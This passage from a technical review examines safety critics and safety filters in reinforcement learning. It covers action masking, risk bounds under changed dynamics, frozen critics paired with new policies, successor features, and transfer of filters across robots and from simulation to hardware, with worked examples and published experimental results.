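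Srinivasan and colleagues also say that masking works if the policy was trained separately from the critic, because the masked policy will be at least as safe as the one the critic learned about. The ledge is a counterexample to this too. The source policy's discounted risk is 0.1 × 0.0895, or about 0.009, while the agent that always stays has a discounted risk of 0.219.

Two stronger premises would repair the theorem:

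- every possible transition into failure has a probability above the threshold divided by the discount
- in every safe state, at least one of the policy's actions passes the mask

Any action that risks immediate failure then scores above the threshold, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent never takes such an action and so never fails, even with a frozen critic. If the probability of falling from the ledge were 0.15, "stay" would score at least 0.105 and the critic would veto it. But this version applies only where there are no small risks. In those settings, a much simpler model that predicted failure one step ahead would protect the agent just as well.

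The theorem's corollary is that every policy SQRL produces during fine-tuning will be safe. Its proof uses a critic recomputed for each new policy, not a frozen one. If a critic is exact for the masked policy it constrains, the conclusion is easy to prove because the policy's risk is an average of the scores of its permitted actions, all of which are below the threshold. On the ledge, recomputing the critic for the agent that always stays would raise the score to 0.219 and lead to a veto.

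Engineers could in principle retrain the critic on the old source data as the policy changes, without causing new failures. This is possible because the Bellman equation takes the next action from whichever policy they want to assess. The dynamics would have to be the same, and the data would have to cover what the new policy does.

### A guarantee for a frozen critic

A weaker guarantee does hold for a frozen critic when the dynamics stay the same. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare each action with what a backup policy would do. If the action would raise the discounted risk by more than a margin η, the backup policy takes over. They prove that, whatever policy the agent follows, its discounted risk is at most

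risk of the backup policy + η / (1 − γ)

The division by 1 − γ appears because the agent can add a risk of up to η at every step, and the discounted sum η + γη + γ²η + … equals η / (1 − γ).

The ledge example shows how these additions build up. If the backup policy is the source policy, which has a risk of 0.009, each decision to stay raises the risk by 0.0895 − 0.009, or about 0.0805. The agent faces the same decision at the next step with probability 0.88, which the discount reduces to a weight of 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.616. The total risk is 0.009 + 0.0805 / (1 − 0.616), which rounds to the same 0.219 as before. With a margin of 0.1, the theorem's upper bound is 0.009 + 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.342.

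A threshold for single actions is therefore not a limit on total risk. Keeping the total below 0.1 on the ledge would require a margin of about 0.027, and with that margin the backup policy would replace "stay". At a discount of 0.99, the margin would have to be 0.001 even if the backup policy had no risk of its own. That margin is much smaller than the errors to expect from a neural network.

Wagener and colleagues also allow for inexact critics. If no score is wrong by more than δ, the bound rises by (1 + γ) × δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With δ = 0.01, this adds 0.057 at a discount of 0.7 and 1.99 at a discount of 0.99. The second bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The error limit must also hold for every state and action, so poor data coverage can invalidate the guarantee.

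The safest possible policy is recommended as the ideal backup. Among the rules that achieve the lowest possible risk with a margin of zero, the one based on this policy gives the agent the most freedom before the backup takes over.

### How far new dynamics can shift the scores

SQRL's theorem also requires the source and target tasks to have the same dynamics, a premise that Srinivasan and colleagues do not state. The critic is exact for the source dynamics, but the theorem is about the target task. If the dynamics differ, the source data may include every state and action on the target task and still show the wrong consequences.

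For a fixed continuation policy, a short calculation bounds the error caused by the change in dynamics. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let d be the largest such distance between the source and target dynamics, over all states and actions. Let D be the largest difference between the correct source and target scores for the same action.

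The scores of an action can differ for two reasons. The states that follow may have different scores, which accounts for at most D. The action may also lead to those states with different probabilities, which accounts for at most d, because all scores lie between 0 and 1. Both differences arise one step later, so the discount applies to them:

D ≤ γ × (D + d)

D ≤ γ × d / (1 − γ)

The error is at most 2.33 × d at a discount of 0.7 and at most 99 × d at a discount of 0.99. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the transition probabilities must agree to within 0.043 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. The same bound holds for the safest continuation, because changing every score by at most D changes the lowest score by at most D.

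A low discount makes the critic less sensitive to new dynamics, but only because it gives so little weight to later failures. Suppose a simulator leaves out a hazard that gives the real robot a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step, whatever action it takes. If the robot can't fail in any other way, a critic trained in the simulator outputs a score of 0. The correct score is 0.09 at a discount of 0.99, close to the maximum error of 0.099. At a discount of 0.7, the correct score is only 0.002, so the frozen critic is almost right, but the robot still has a 39% chance of falling in a 500-step episode.

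Suppose the probability of falling off the ledge rises from 0.12 in the source setting to 0.2 on the target task, perhaps because the surface is wet. The table gives the correct scores for "stay" at a discount of 0.7.

| What the agent does at later steps | Fall probability 0.12 | Fall probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves | 0.084 | 0.14 |
| Stays one time in ten | 0.0895 | 0.148 |
| Always stays | 0.219 | 0.318 |

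A frozen critic trained on the policy that stays one time in ten outputs 0.0895 in every case. Under the new dynamics, it should veto "stay" even if the agent's policy has not changed, but it still allows the action. A critic that scores actions under the safest continuation makes the same mistake, outputting 0.084 when the correct score is 0.14. The error of 0.059 in the middle row is well below the theoretical maximum of 0.187 because this agent soon leaves the ledge.

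The bound is useless for many robots. If a simulated leg is slightly too light, the real leg will end each step in a slightly different position. Without random noise, each position occurs with certainty, so the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions is 1, even if the positions are a millimetre apart. A useful guarantee needs some reason to expect small physical differences to have small effects.

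### Guarantees for cascade systems

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) give such a reason for one class of machines in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. "Zero-shot" means that the agent does no further learning after transfer. In a cascade system, one group of variables influences a second group, but the second does not influence the first. For example, the tilt of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) determines which way it accelerates, but its position and speed do not affect how it tilts.

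They train a policy in a simplified model where the drone takes up any commanded tilt at once. On the full system, a separate controller turns the drone towards the commanded angle, with some delay. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- If the actual tilt equals the commanded one, the drone moves exactly as in the simplified model.
- At each step, the expected tracking error (the gap between actual and commanded tilt) is at most α times the previous error plus β times the expected change in the command, where α is below 1.
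- The expected changes in the command add up to no more than D over the whole flight. (This D is unrelated to the one in the previous calculation.)
- A small change in tilt changes the probabilities of the next position and speed by at most L times its size.

The drone must also start from the same distribution of positions and speeds in both models. If the policy satisfies a risk limit of δ in the simplified model, the full system stays safe for the whole flight with probability at least

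1 − δ − L × (e₀ + β × D) / (1 − α)

where e₀ is the initial tracking error. With made-up values of L = 1, e₀ = 0.01, β = 0.1 and D = 0.4, the transfer costs at most 0.1 in safety if α is 0.5, and at most 0.5 if α is 0.9. Engineers can compensate by setting a stricter risk limit during training.

The proof starts from a general result that adds up the differences between the two models at each step. If the models differed by 0.01 at every step, the guarantee would be worthless after 100 steps. The cascade structure avoids this because the controller keeps reducing the tracking error. When the commands settle, the differences shrink and their sum stays bounded, however long the flight lasts. If the policy keeps changing its commands, D grows with the length of the flight and the guarantee weakens.

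The structure also gives engineers something they can measure and improve without estimating the difference between two complete sets of transition probabilities. They can tune the controller without retraining the policy. The theorem is about transferring a policy, not a critic, but the same step-by-step differences would bound the error of a critic trained in the simplified model, as long as its continuation policy stayed fixed.

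Rabiei and colleagues tested one trained policy on a simulated quadrotor with many controller settings, from 100 starting points per setting. The drone had to reach a target on the edge of the permitted area, so even a small overshoot counted as a failure. Failures occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped, with a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second and a damping ratio of at most 0.6. Tracking errors were also largest with these settings.

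These results agree with the theorem's prediction that better tracking makes transfer safer, but they do not test the size of the bound. The equations given for the simulated drone contain no random noise, so two slightly different tilts always lead to different speeds. The total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is therefore 1, however small the difference in tilt, and no finite L satisfies the last condition in the list. The numerical guarantee would apply to a drone whose motion includes enough noise, such as gusts of wind, to make the effects of small tracking errors hard to distinguish.

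## Experiments in which the task changes and the dynamics do not

If only the goal changes, the source data still show the correct consequences of every action they contain. The correct scores for a critic that assumes a fixed continuation policy also stay the same, as the viability argument implies. So when an agent whose actions are filtered by such a critic fails, the cause is a gap in the source data, an inexact network or a filter that reacts too late. These experiments are therefore useful for testing how well a critic was trained. They are also the easiest kind of transfer. The source setting and the target task usually run in the same simulator, so success is little evidence of how a critic trained in simulation will perform on a real machine.

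Srinivasan and colleagues changed the task by raising their walking robot's target speed, but they also kept its pretrained policy. A stricter test pairs a frozen critic with an untrained policy.

### A frozen critic and an untrained policy

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, ran this test with agents that learn to reach any position in a given range. The policy takes both the state and the goal as input. They compare the agent to a hiker, who can cross unfamiliar ground at little risk because keeping one's balance works the same way everywhere. Their method similarly relies on the fact that a drone's physics doesn't depend on its position in the room or its goal.

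Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first train a recovery policy, which they call the safety policy, to bring the system into a set of calm states and keep it there. The reward is 1 for each step in that set and 0 otherwise. Training episodes can start anywhere, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a real robot. They then freeze the recovery policy and its critics and train a new policy, starting from random weights, to reach goals.

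The two kinds of critic estimate recovery time and closeness to failure, not the probability of failure. If the recovery policy needs T steps to reach the calm states and then stays there, its discounted return is γ^T / (1 − γ), so T can be calculated from the return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a return of 74 means about 30 steps, and a return of 49.5 means about 70. The second kind of critic estimates how close the system will come to failure on the way, from −1 in the middle of the permitted range to 0 at its limits.

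The second critic makes up for a weakness in the first. The system never reaches the calm states from a doomed state, so the first critic should predict an infinite time there. But a neural network is a continuous function and tends to give a doomed state nearly the same score as its safe neighbours. The second critic predicts distance to the limits, which has no such jump. Both critics learn the whole distribution of outcomes, and the algorithm uses the average of the worst 10%.

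The recovery policy takes over when the predicted time to safety exceeds one threshold and returns control when the time falls below another. It also takes over if the second critic predicts that the system will come within 10% of a limit.

Under this rule, while the goal policy is in control, the critics score the action that the recovery policy would take, not the one the agent is about to take. The check therefore tests whether the agent can still recover from its current state, but the agent's next action may take it to a state from which it can't. The advantage is that the critics mostly score the kind of action they were trained on.

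The first test system is a cart that balances a pole while moving to a chosen point on a 4.8-metre track. The second is a simulated drone with limits on its tilt, in a space six metres square and three metres high. Both fail if the agent acts at random or does almost nothing, so an emergency stop would not keep either system safe.

In the worst training runs, the cart failed 27 times and the drone failed 7 times, while some runs had no failures. Training lasts 500,000 steps for the cart and 1 million for the drone, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the worst runs failed in at most 2.7% and 0.35% of episodes, respectively. An unprotected agent, which combined SAC with a standard method for learning from missed goals, failed much more often.

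The protected cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the unprotected agent. The drone reached almost as many goals with protection as without it, though its results varied more between runs.

The goals the cart missed were mostly near the ends of the track. This is because the outermost goals are 2.16 metres from the centre, which is also where the 10% margin begins, since the cart fails at 2.4 metres. If the cart overshoots one of these goals even slightly, it enters the margin and the recovery policy pulls it back.

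With both thresholds set to 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but had a very poor safety record. The best compromise was for the recovery policy to take over at 70 and return control at 30. For the drone, equal thresholds of 10 were safest, and unequal thresholds made its behaviour less stable. Including the second critic in the recovery policy's training helped the cart but raised the drone's worst result from 7 mistakes to 10.

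Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues compared these settings on the target tasks. The cart made 27 mistakes with the compromise thresholds and the drone made 7 with its safest settings, but neither figure includes the mistakes made while finding those settings. Anyone using the method on a real robot would have to choose the thresholds without that search, or search in a simulator and hope that the same thresholds work on the robot.

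### What the pretraining data left out

The 12 cart runs used four recovery policies, which differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. Three goal policies learned with each. One recovery policy allowed no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25 in one run. Changing the seed can therefore change whether the critic works perfectly on the new task, and an engineer who pretrains only one critic will not know whether it does.

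To find the cause, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues examined the recorded episodes that ended in a mistake. In all of the cart's failures, the recovery policy was already in control but had taken over too late.

Copies of the same critic also gave different scores before a failure. The method trains five copies of each critic on the same data, starting from different random weights. The copies learn similar scores where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, each copy's score depends largely on its starting weights, so the five scores spread out. In a plot of one failed episode, the spread became very large shortly before the mistake. It also rose and fell as control passed between the two policies, because the goal policy drove the cart into states that the recovery policy had seldom visited.

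This happened even though pretraining episodes could start anywhere. A likely reason is that a competent recovery policy quickly leaves the dangerous states it starts in, so most of its data come from safe ones.

Disagreement between critics could serve as an alarm, since an agent can measure it before anything goes wrong. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using it to trigger the recovery policy, or training that policy further on the target task, but leave both to future work. They illustrate the pattern with a typical failure but do not report how often the critics disagreed when no failure followed. If such false alarms are common, they would stop the agent from exploring at all.

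Poor coverage does more harm when a critic has to compare many different actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* studies a robot arm that uses camera images to lift an open bag of sweets. Its filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps a sufficient margin of safety, rather than simply handing control to the recovery policy. It can score 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds, and few of them resemble the actions in the recovery policy's own data.

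The remedy is to take half of the critic's training trajectories from the recovery policy and half from the task policy. In one test, the arm followed a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets without a filter. When the critic was trained without task data, the filter made erratic corrections and the arm spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. With the mixed data, the arm spilled them less often, and the filter removed the dangerous part of the movement so that the arm slid the bag along the table.

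A larger test, with 60 trials for each method and a learned task policy, had a more striking result but gives weaker evidence about coverage. Without a filter, the arm lifted the bag safely in 38% of trials and spilled it in the other 62%. The full method had no spills and lifted the bag in 80%. A simpler filter, which used the same critic but only switched to the recovery policy, also had no spills but succeeded in only 38%. So did the full method without its second remedy, a smoother measure of how close the robot is to failure. The gain from 38% to 80% therefore depended on both the finer corrections and the smoother measure. This test had no version without the mixed data, so the evidence for mixing comes from the fixed lift test.

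Mixing also makes the critic harder to reuse. It requires a task policy that is fixed before the critic is trained, and an agent learning a new task has no such policy. For the task half of the data, the Bellman target also uses the task policy's next action. This makes the continuation policy partly the task policy, so the critic's scores may be wrong for a robot with a different task.

### Filters used with other policies

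Sue and colleagues obtained varied data without a finished task policy. They trained a safety agent and a task agent at the same time in one simulator. The agents shared their experience, and each stored it in its own buffer. In the main test, a simulated car had to reach a goal and the shortest route crossed a forbidden area, so the safety critic learned from an agent that had a reason to enter it.

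They then combined the trained filter with four policies that had not learned alongside it, one of which steered at random. Over ten runs of 100 episodes each, the car stayed safe in every episode with three of the policies and in 98.8% with the fourth. Sue and colleagues attribute the unsafe episodes to the filter's replacement actions, which are partly random. Without the filter, their original task policy stayed safe in only 1.7% of episodes.

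This is good evidence that one critic can work with several policies, but the car's average return fell from 46.4 to 7.1 with the filter. Two other methods with perfect safety records had even lower returns, at 2.8 and −2.1. Sue and colleagues warn that the agent may get stuck when the task and the filter conflict strongly.

The hardware test used a soft silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. A fixed series of commands moved the limb around a diamond-shaped path, and the filter had to keep it from bending more than 30 degrees. The simulator used for training had a typical error of about 15 degrees, half the permitted bend, so the dynamics changed along with the task. The filter succeeded, but only with a threshold of 90, where the theory gives 0. This very cautious threshold made up for the difference in dynamics.

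Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested whether a policy should learn with a safety filter in place. In their game, two four-legged robots on a small field each try to reach a line at the opposite end. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. First, a recovery policy and a safety critic learn to keep the robot safe from an opponent trained to make it fail. The researchers then freeze this filter, and the robots learn the game in a simulator while the filter corrects their unsafe actions.

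The robots trained this way won 76.5% of their games and completed 90.0% without a violation. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, they won 77.5% and were safe in 87.9%. Wu and colleagues compared them with robots trained by four other methods and then added the same filter to those robots after training. The table shows the results for the attack-and-defence game.

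| Training method | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added later | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 69.7% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 68.9% | 76.6% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 46.9% | 71.4% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 67.6% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four groups safer, but none came close to the 87.9% safe games of the robots that had learned with it. Three of the four groups also won less often. Results varied widely between training runs, so the small drop in safety in the first row means little. The added filter worked better in the symmetric game, where it brought the other robots to between 84% and 92% safe games, about the same as the robots trained with it. However, they still won at most 54% of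 their games.

Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter has to intervene repeatedly. Each intervention delays the robot, and an imperfect critic can make an error each time. A policy trained with the filter learns which actions the filter allows. A frozen critic's safety record therefore depends on the policy it is paired with, even when the dynamics stay the same. This favors training the new policy behind the critic from the first step over attaching the critic to a finished policy.

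Even the best robots broke a rule in 10% to 12% of their games. By contrast, Oh and colleagues, whose theorem assumes a perfect filter, observed no violations while training agents on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. An opponent that actively causes trouble is a much harder test of a learned filter than a fixed obstacle.

Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot against a human in the attack-and-defence game, with ten rounds in each role. As the attacker, their robot reached the line seven times and was safe eight times. As the defender, it held the human off seven times and was safe nine times. The other methods had no filter in this experiment. The best of them reached the line five times as the attacker and was safe six times. One of these methods was safe in all ten rounds as the defender but never stopped the human. With so few rounds, the smaller differences could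 be due to chance.

### Learning what to avoid from earlier tasks

All these critics depend on someone defining failure. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues instead infer what to avoid from the ordinary Q-functions of tasks the agent has already learned. An action that is bad in all of those tasks, such as walking into a wall, is probably bad in the next one too.

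For each earlier task, the method measures how far an action's value falls below the best action's value, as a fraction of the best value. It averages these fractions over the tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of how well the tasks agree. If the product exceeds a threshold, the method uses the Bellman equation in reverse to estimate the reward the action must have earned in each task. A new Q-function then learns from these estimates. When the agent explores on a new task, it rejects most actions that this Q-function scores below average.

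The measure of agreement is rather weak. Suppose there are four earlier tasks, and an action has a shortfall of 1 in two of them and 0 in the others. The average is 0.5 and the agreement is 0.92, so the product is 0.46. This is above the threshold of 0.35 in their first experiment, so the method would count the action as bad in general even though it had a shortfall in only half the tasks. The result is closer to a record of which actions have usually been unprofitable than to a safety Q-function.

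Karimpanal and colleagues also calculate how much such a record helps. If there are n possible actions, of which U are unsafe, and the record identifies a proportion C of the unsafe ones, then using it with probability ρ multiplies the rate of unsafe exploratory actions by

1 − ρ × (n × C − U) / (n − U)

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ = 0.95, a record that identifies 90% of unsafe actions reduces the rate to 18% of its former value, while a record that identifies only 25% does not reduce it. The formula covers only actions the agent tries in order to explore. The method does not check actions the agent takes because it estimates they are best.

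An agent that had learned to reach four goals in a grid of rooms hit fewer obstacles while learning to reach a fifth. The method also reduced accidents in a second grid, where the danger was water, and in a simulated robot task with 12 hazards. In the robot task, a rival method that received the failure signal directly was much safer but learned the task poorly. The failure signal evidently contains information that rewards from earlier tasks do not fully provide.

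Karimpanal and colleagues then altered the grid in four ways to test whether the old Q-function was a useful starting point for learning a new one. It lowered the initial error in the three layouts where they had added or removed obstacles. In the fourth, they moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right, and the old Q-function slightly raised the error because it stores estimates of danger by grid position, many of which were wrong after the shift. The experiment measured learning error rather than collisions. It also changed more than the task, since moving an obstacle changes both where the agent can go and where it can fail.

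### When a different event counts as failure

A critic trained on one failure indicator cannot predict a different kind of failure. Suppose a robot arm has learned to avoid hitting the table and must now also keep a cup upright. The critic's score is a single number that estimates only the risk of hitting the table. If the old data include the cup's angle, engineers can relabel the data and train a new critic without causing new accidents. Otherwise they need to collect new data.

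Successor features avoid this retraining in some cases. They record what will happen after an action as a list of separate quantities, which a user can combine in different ways later. Let φ be a list of features that describe a single step. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of those features under a given continuation policy, and they obey their own Bellman equation:

ψ(s, a) = E [φ(s, a, s′) + γ × ψ(s′, a′)]

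If the cost of a step is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then the expected discounted cost of an action is the same weighted sum of its successor features, w · ψ(s, a).

For example, suppose the two features indicate whether a robot is on red floor or on blue floor, and an action has successor features of 0.3 and 1.2. If only red floor is forbidden, the weights are 1 and 0 and the cost is 0.3. If blue floor becomes forbidden too, the weights become 1 and 1 and the cost is 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5.

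One of the method's three limits is that the new cost must be a linear combination of features chosen in advance. A rule against green floor, or against red floor only when the robot carries a load, would need another feature.

The result is also not a probability, since it can exceed 1, as the cost of 1.5 does. The Bellman equation for failure stops counting at the first failure, while successor features count all the time spent in forbidden states. The discounted count is never lower than the discounted probability of failing at least once, so a threshold on it is conservative. But learning the count requires source data on what happens after the robot enters a forbidden state, and there is none if every episode ends there.

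Finally, successor features depend on the continuation policy, so the figure of 1.2 for blue floor applies to a robot that had no reason to avoid that floor.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, reduce this last problem by keeping the successor features of several earlier policies. For each possible action, the agent calculates the reward and safety it could expect from then following each old policy. It adds the reward to the safety multiplied by a weight λ, and takes the action with the highest total. Feng and colleagues estimate λ from the old policies to avoid learning it by trial and error on the new task. They prove that the possible loss grows with the error in λ and with the difference between the new task's weights and those of the most similar earlier task. An agent can thus calculate at once how safe its old policies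 are under a very different definition of failure, but those policies may not help it much in avoiding that failure.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a grid with 128 tasks in sequence, a two-jointed arm, and a wheeled robot that had to avoid traps. It generally had the fewest failures of the methods that reused earlier learning. Two methods that started each task from scratch failed more often and earned less reward. Estimating λ also led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. The agents still failed at times because they took some random actions to explore. When the researchers turned off this random exploration halfway through the grid tasks, failures almost stopped.

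In all three environments, the unsafe regions stayed the same from task to task, and only the goals and rewards changed. The experiments support using successor features to carry safety over to new tasks, but they don't test the method on a new definition of failure, where it should have its greatest advantage over an ordinary critic.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) presents a method designed for cases such as moving obstacles. The method uses a single weight matrix to separate dynamics, rewards and costs. When the costs change, supervised learning can update this matrix while the rest of the network stays fixed.

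Other researchers make the definition of failure an input to the critic. In *AnySafe* (2025), training repeatedly picks a random image from the data and treats the situation it shows as the failure. After training, the user supplies an image of what the robot should avoid, and a calibrated threshold determines how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a critic that receives the rule in words. Neither approach needs a hand-written list of features, but in both, training must cover failure definitions as well as states and actions. A critic trained only to avoid spills and collisions may give a meaningless score when the new rule concerns heat.

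## Experiments with a frozen critic under new dynamics, on new robots and on hardware

A frozen critic's weights stay fixed when the dynamics change, but its inputs can include information about the change. A critic that receives only a robot's joint angles, tilt and speed gives an action the same score on ice as on carpet. If it also receives an estimate of how much the robot is slipping, it can score the action differently on the two surfaces.

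SQRL's friction test made one modest change. Later researchers have tried larger changes, and some give the critic a description of the robot's body or a running measurement of how far the robot strays from its commands.

### One critic for several robots

Tabbara and colleagues built CrossSafe to test whether a critic can protect a robot it did not train on. They used five simulated two-armed robots. The Franka-Panda has seven joints per arm, and the others have six. Each robot performed five tasks, such as putting bread in a basket or stacking two blocks, with a drink carton in the way. An ordinary motion planner controlled the arms but ignored the carton, so only the filter could prevent a collision.

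Robots with different numbers of joints need different numbers of inputs, which an ordinary network can't accept. CrossSafe therefore describes each moving link, the rigid segment between two joints, with the same 16 numbers:

- its position relative to the base of the arm, divided by the arm's reach (three numbers)
- its orientation (four numbers)
- its linear and angular velocity (six numbers)
- how far along the arm it is, which arm it belongs to and how open the gripper is (three numbers)

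Dividing by the reach gives a long arm and a short arm similar inputs when they are in the same pose. The inputs use the velocities of the links because, at the same joint speed, the end of a long link moves faster than the end of a short one.

A pretrained network, HoloBrain-0, supplies further information about each link and turns the camera images into patches with known positions in space. CrossSafe combines the link information with the patches, using the distance and direction from each link to each patch. To score an action, it calculates how the proposed joint movements would shift every link, scores each link separately and takes a smoothed minimum of the scores. A single link in danger therefore gives the whole action a low score, however many links the robot has.

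If the score is zero or higher, the robot carries out the planner's action. A negative score is a prediction that the robot, or an object it holds, will hit the carton. In that case, a recovery policy chooses the joint movements instead, and the planner then replans from the arms' new position.

The filter checks an action every 40 milliseconds of simulated time, but one pass through the networks took 73 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. A simulator can pause until the computation finishes, but a real arm would need faster networks or less frequent checks.

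### Results on familiar and unfamiliar robots

Tabbara and colleagues trained five versions of the filter, each on four of five robots, with a different robot left out each time. They then tested every version on all five robots. Without a filter, the robots hit the carton in 64.1% of episodes. The filters reduced this to 39.8% on the robots used in training and 49.8% on the robot left out.

The table gives the averages over the five tasks for each robot, with the success rates calculated from the published results for each task.

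| Robot | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: trained on this robot | Collisions: robot left out | Success: no filter | Success: trained on this robot | Success: robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 29.2% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 45.2% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 27.9% | 30.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% | 37.2% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
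| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 24.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |

With a filter trained on it, the Aloha-AgileX had by far the lowest collision rate, but it completed only 2.2% of its tasks, so the filter probably prevented collisions largely by preventing the robot from doing its tasks. This robot accounts for more than half of the gap in collision rates between familiar and unfamiliar robots. Without it, the average rates are 46.5% for familiar robots and 51.2% for unfamiliar ones.

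On the Piper, the unfamiliar filter raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%, or 11 more collisions in 250 episodes. Because the scenes were the same with and without the filter, the extra collisions must come from the filter's movements or from the new plans that followed them. A frozen critic on the wrong robot can therefore miss dangers and also interrupt movements that would have been harmless.

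The ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG had fewer collisions when the filter had not been trained on them. Leaving a robot out of training is unlikely to help, so this probably reflects differences between training runs. Each "left out" result comes from a single trained filter, so small differences in the table mean little.

The Franka-Panda is the hardest test because it has seven joints and the filter had trained only on arms with six. The filter still reduced the collision rate slightly, from 66.0% to 60.4%, and raised the success rate. Three simpler versions of the filter all increased this robot's collisions. One lacked the extra link features, one lacked the distances and directions to the patches, and one lacked both. Averaged over all the left-out robots, however, the simplest version had a collision rate of 51.5%, close to the full version's 49.8%. The detailed description of the body seems to matter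 most when the new robot's structure differs from those in training.

Even on familiar robots, 40% of episodes ended in a collision, so most of the remaining failures have little to do with transfer. The discount of 0.9 may be part of the reason, because it gives most of the weight to roughly the next ten steps, or only 0.4 seconds.

### Training on one robot or four

Tabbara and colleagues also trained five filters, each on a single robot. These filters had a collision rate of 37.6% on the robots they were trained on, slightly lower than the 39.8% for filters trained on four robots. Their collision rate on other robots was 54.4%, higher than the 49.8% for the filters trained on four.

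This is weak evidence for training on several robots. The averages for individual filters typically differed by about eight points between training runs, more than the 4.6-point difference between the two groups. The filters trained on four robots were better on three of the left-out robots and worse on the Piper and the Aloha-AgileX. They also started with 400 recorded episodes instead of 100, which may explain part of their advantage.

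The left-out robots may not have been entirely new, either. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the original training data for HoloBrain-0, which stayed frozen throughout, may have included them. Only the data used to train the safety components was certain to exclude them. A stricter test would use a robot that is also missing from HoloBrain-0's data.

### Scoring the next state or the action

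A critic can score a state and an action together, or it can score only the next state, as predicted by a dynamics model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

Both critics estimate the probability that the robot will get through a fixed number of steps without failing. The state-only critic h scores an action as h(f(s, a)), where f is a nominal model (the simulator with its standard settings). The state-action critic q learns from recorded actions and what followed them, and scores an action directly as q(s, a).

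The filter also uses the slope of the score. When an action would lower the score too quickly, the filter changes the action in the direction that raises the score fastest, and only as far as necessary. A wrong model can therefore mislead the state-only version in two ways:

- The model may predict the wrong next state, so the filter intervenes when it should not, or fails to intervene when it should.
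- The model may predict the wrong effect of changing the action, so the correction itself goes in the wrong direction. If the model assumes firm ground, for example, it may favour pushing harder with a foot that is about to slip.

Ju and colleagues show the first kind of error in a run over rough ground with strong pushes. For about 15 steps, the predicted next state had a safety score as low as 0.5, while the actual next state scored close to 1. The filter corrected the robot's actions although there was little danger.

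In tests with pushes and rough ground, the robot stayed upright more often with the state-action critic. With random noise in the motor commands, this critic was slightly better when the noise was rare and worse when it was frequent. Ju and colleagues expected the worse result with frequent noise, because the critic takes the action as an input, so noise in the action directly affects the score.

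During training, the simulator randomly varied properties such as the robot's masses and its contact with the ground. The state-action critic learned from this varied data, but the nominal model always used the standard settings. A model fitted to the same data might have closed some of the gap between the two versions. However, the state-action critic learns only the typical consequences of an action across the training conditions, and its estimates will still reflect those if its inputs don't show that the floor is slippery.

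The state-action critic, which was trained on flat ground, became less accurate on rough ground. In a test with pushes on flat ground, it wrongly judged 8.0% of unsafe episodes to be safe. On rough ground, this rose to 17.6%. Its average warning time before a failure fell from 30 steps (0.6 seconds) to 25 steps (0.5 seconds).

When the robot was pushed, a horizon of 25 steps gave the best balance of safety and reward. At 50 steps the filter intervened more often, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. Ju and colleagues think that critics with long horizons are harder to train and fit the training conditions too closely. The result also agrees with the dynamics-error bound, because the effects of a wrong model build up more over a longer horizon.

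Ju and colleagues trained five copies of each critic, and the copies' scores differed more in unfamiliar conditions. The filter relies on the most pessimistic scores, so it tends to intervene sooner when the scores differ more. But larger differences also relax the limit that a corrected action has to meet, which makes the correction smaller. This avoids large changes based on unreliable scores, though it also weakens protection in the situations least familiar to the critic.

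### A laboratory stage between simulation and deployment

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) added a stage between simulation and the real world. The idea comes from engineering practice, where companies test self-driving cars on a track before letting them onto public roads. The robot had to cross furnished rooms using only colour camera images and the distance and direction of its goal.

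In the first stage, "Sim", the robot trains in rooms with randomly placed furniture, where collisions don't matter. It learns a task policy, a recovery policy and a safety critic. The critic predicts the smallest clearance from obstacles the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. When this clearance is too small, a safety filter hands control to the recovery policy. At first the filter is off and the recovery policy chooses most of the actions. As training continues, the task policy chooses more of them and the filter intervenes more often.

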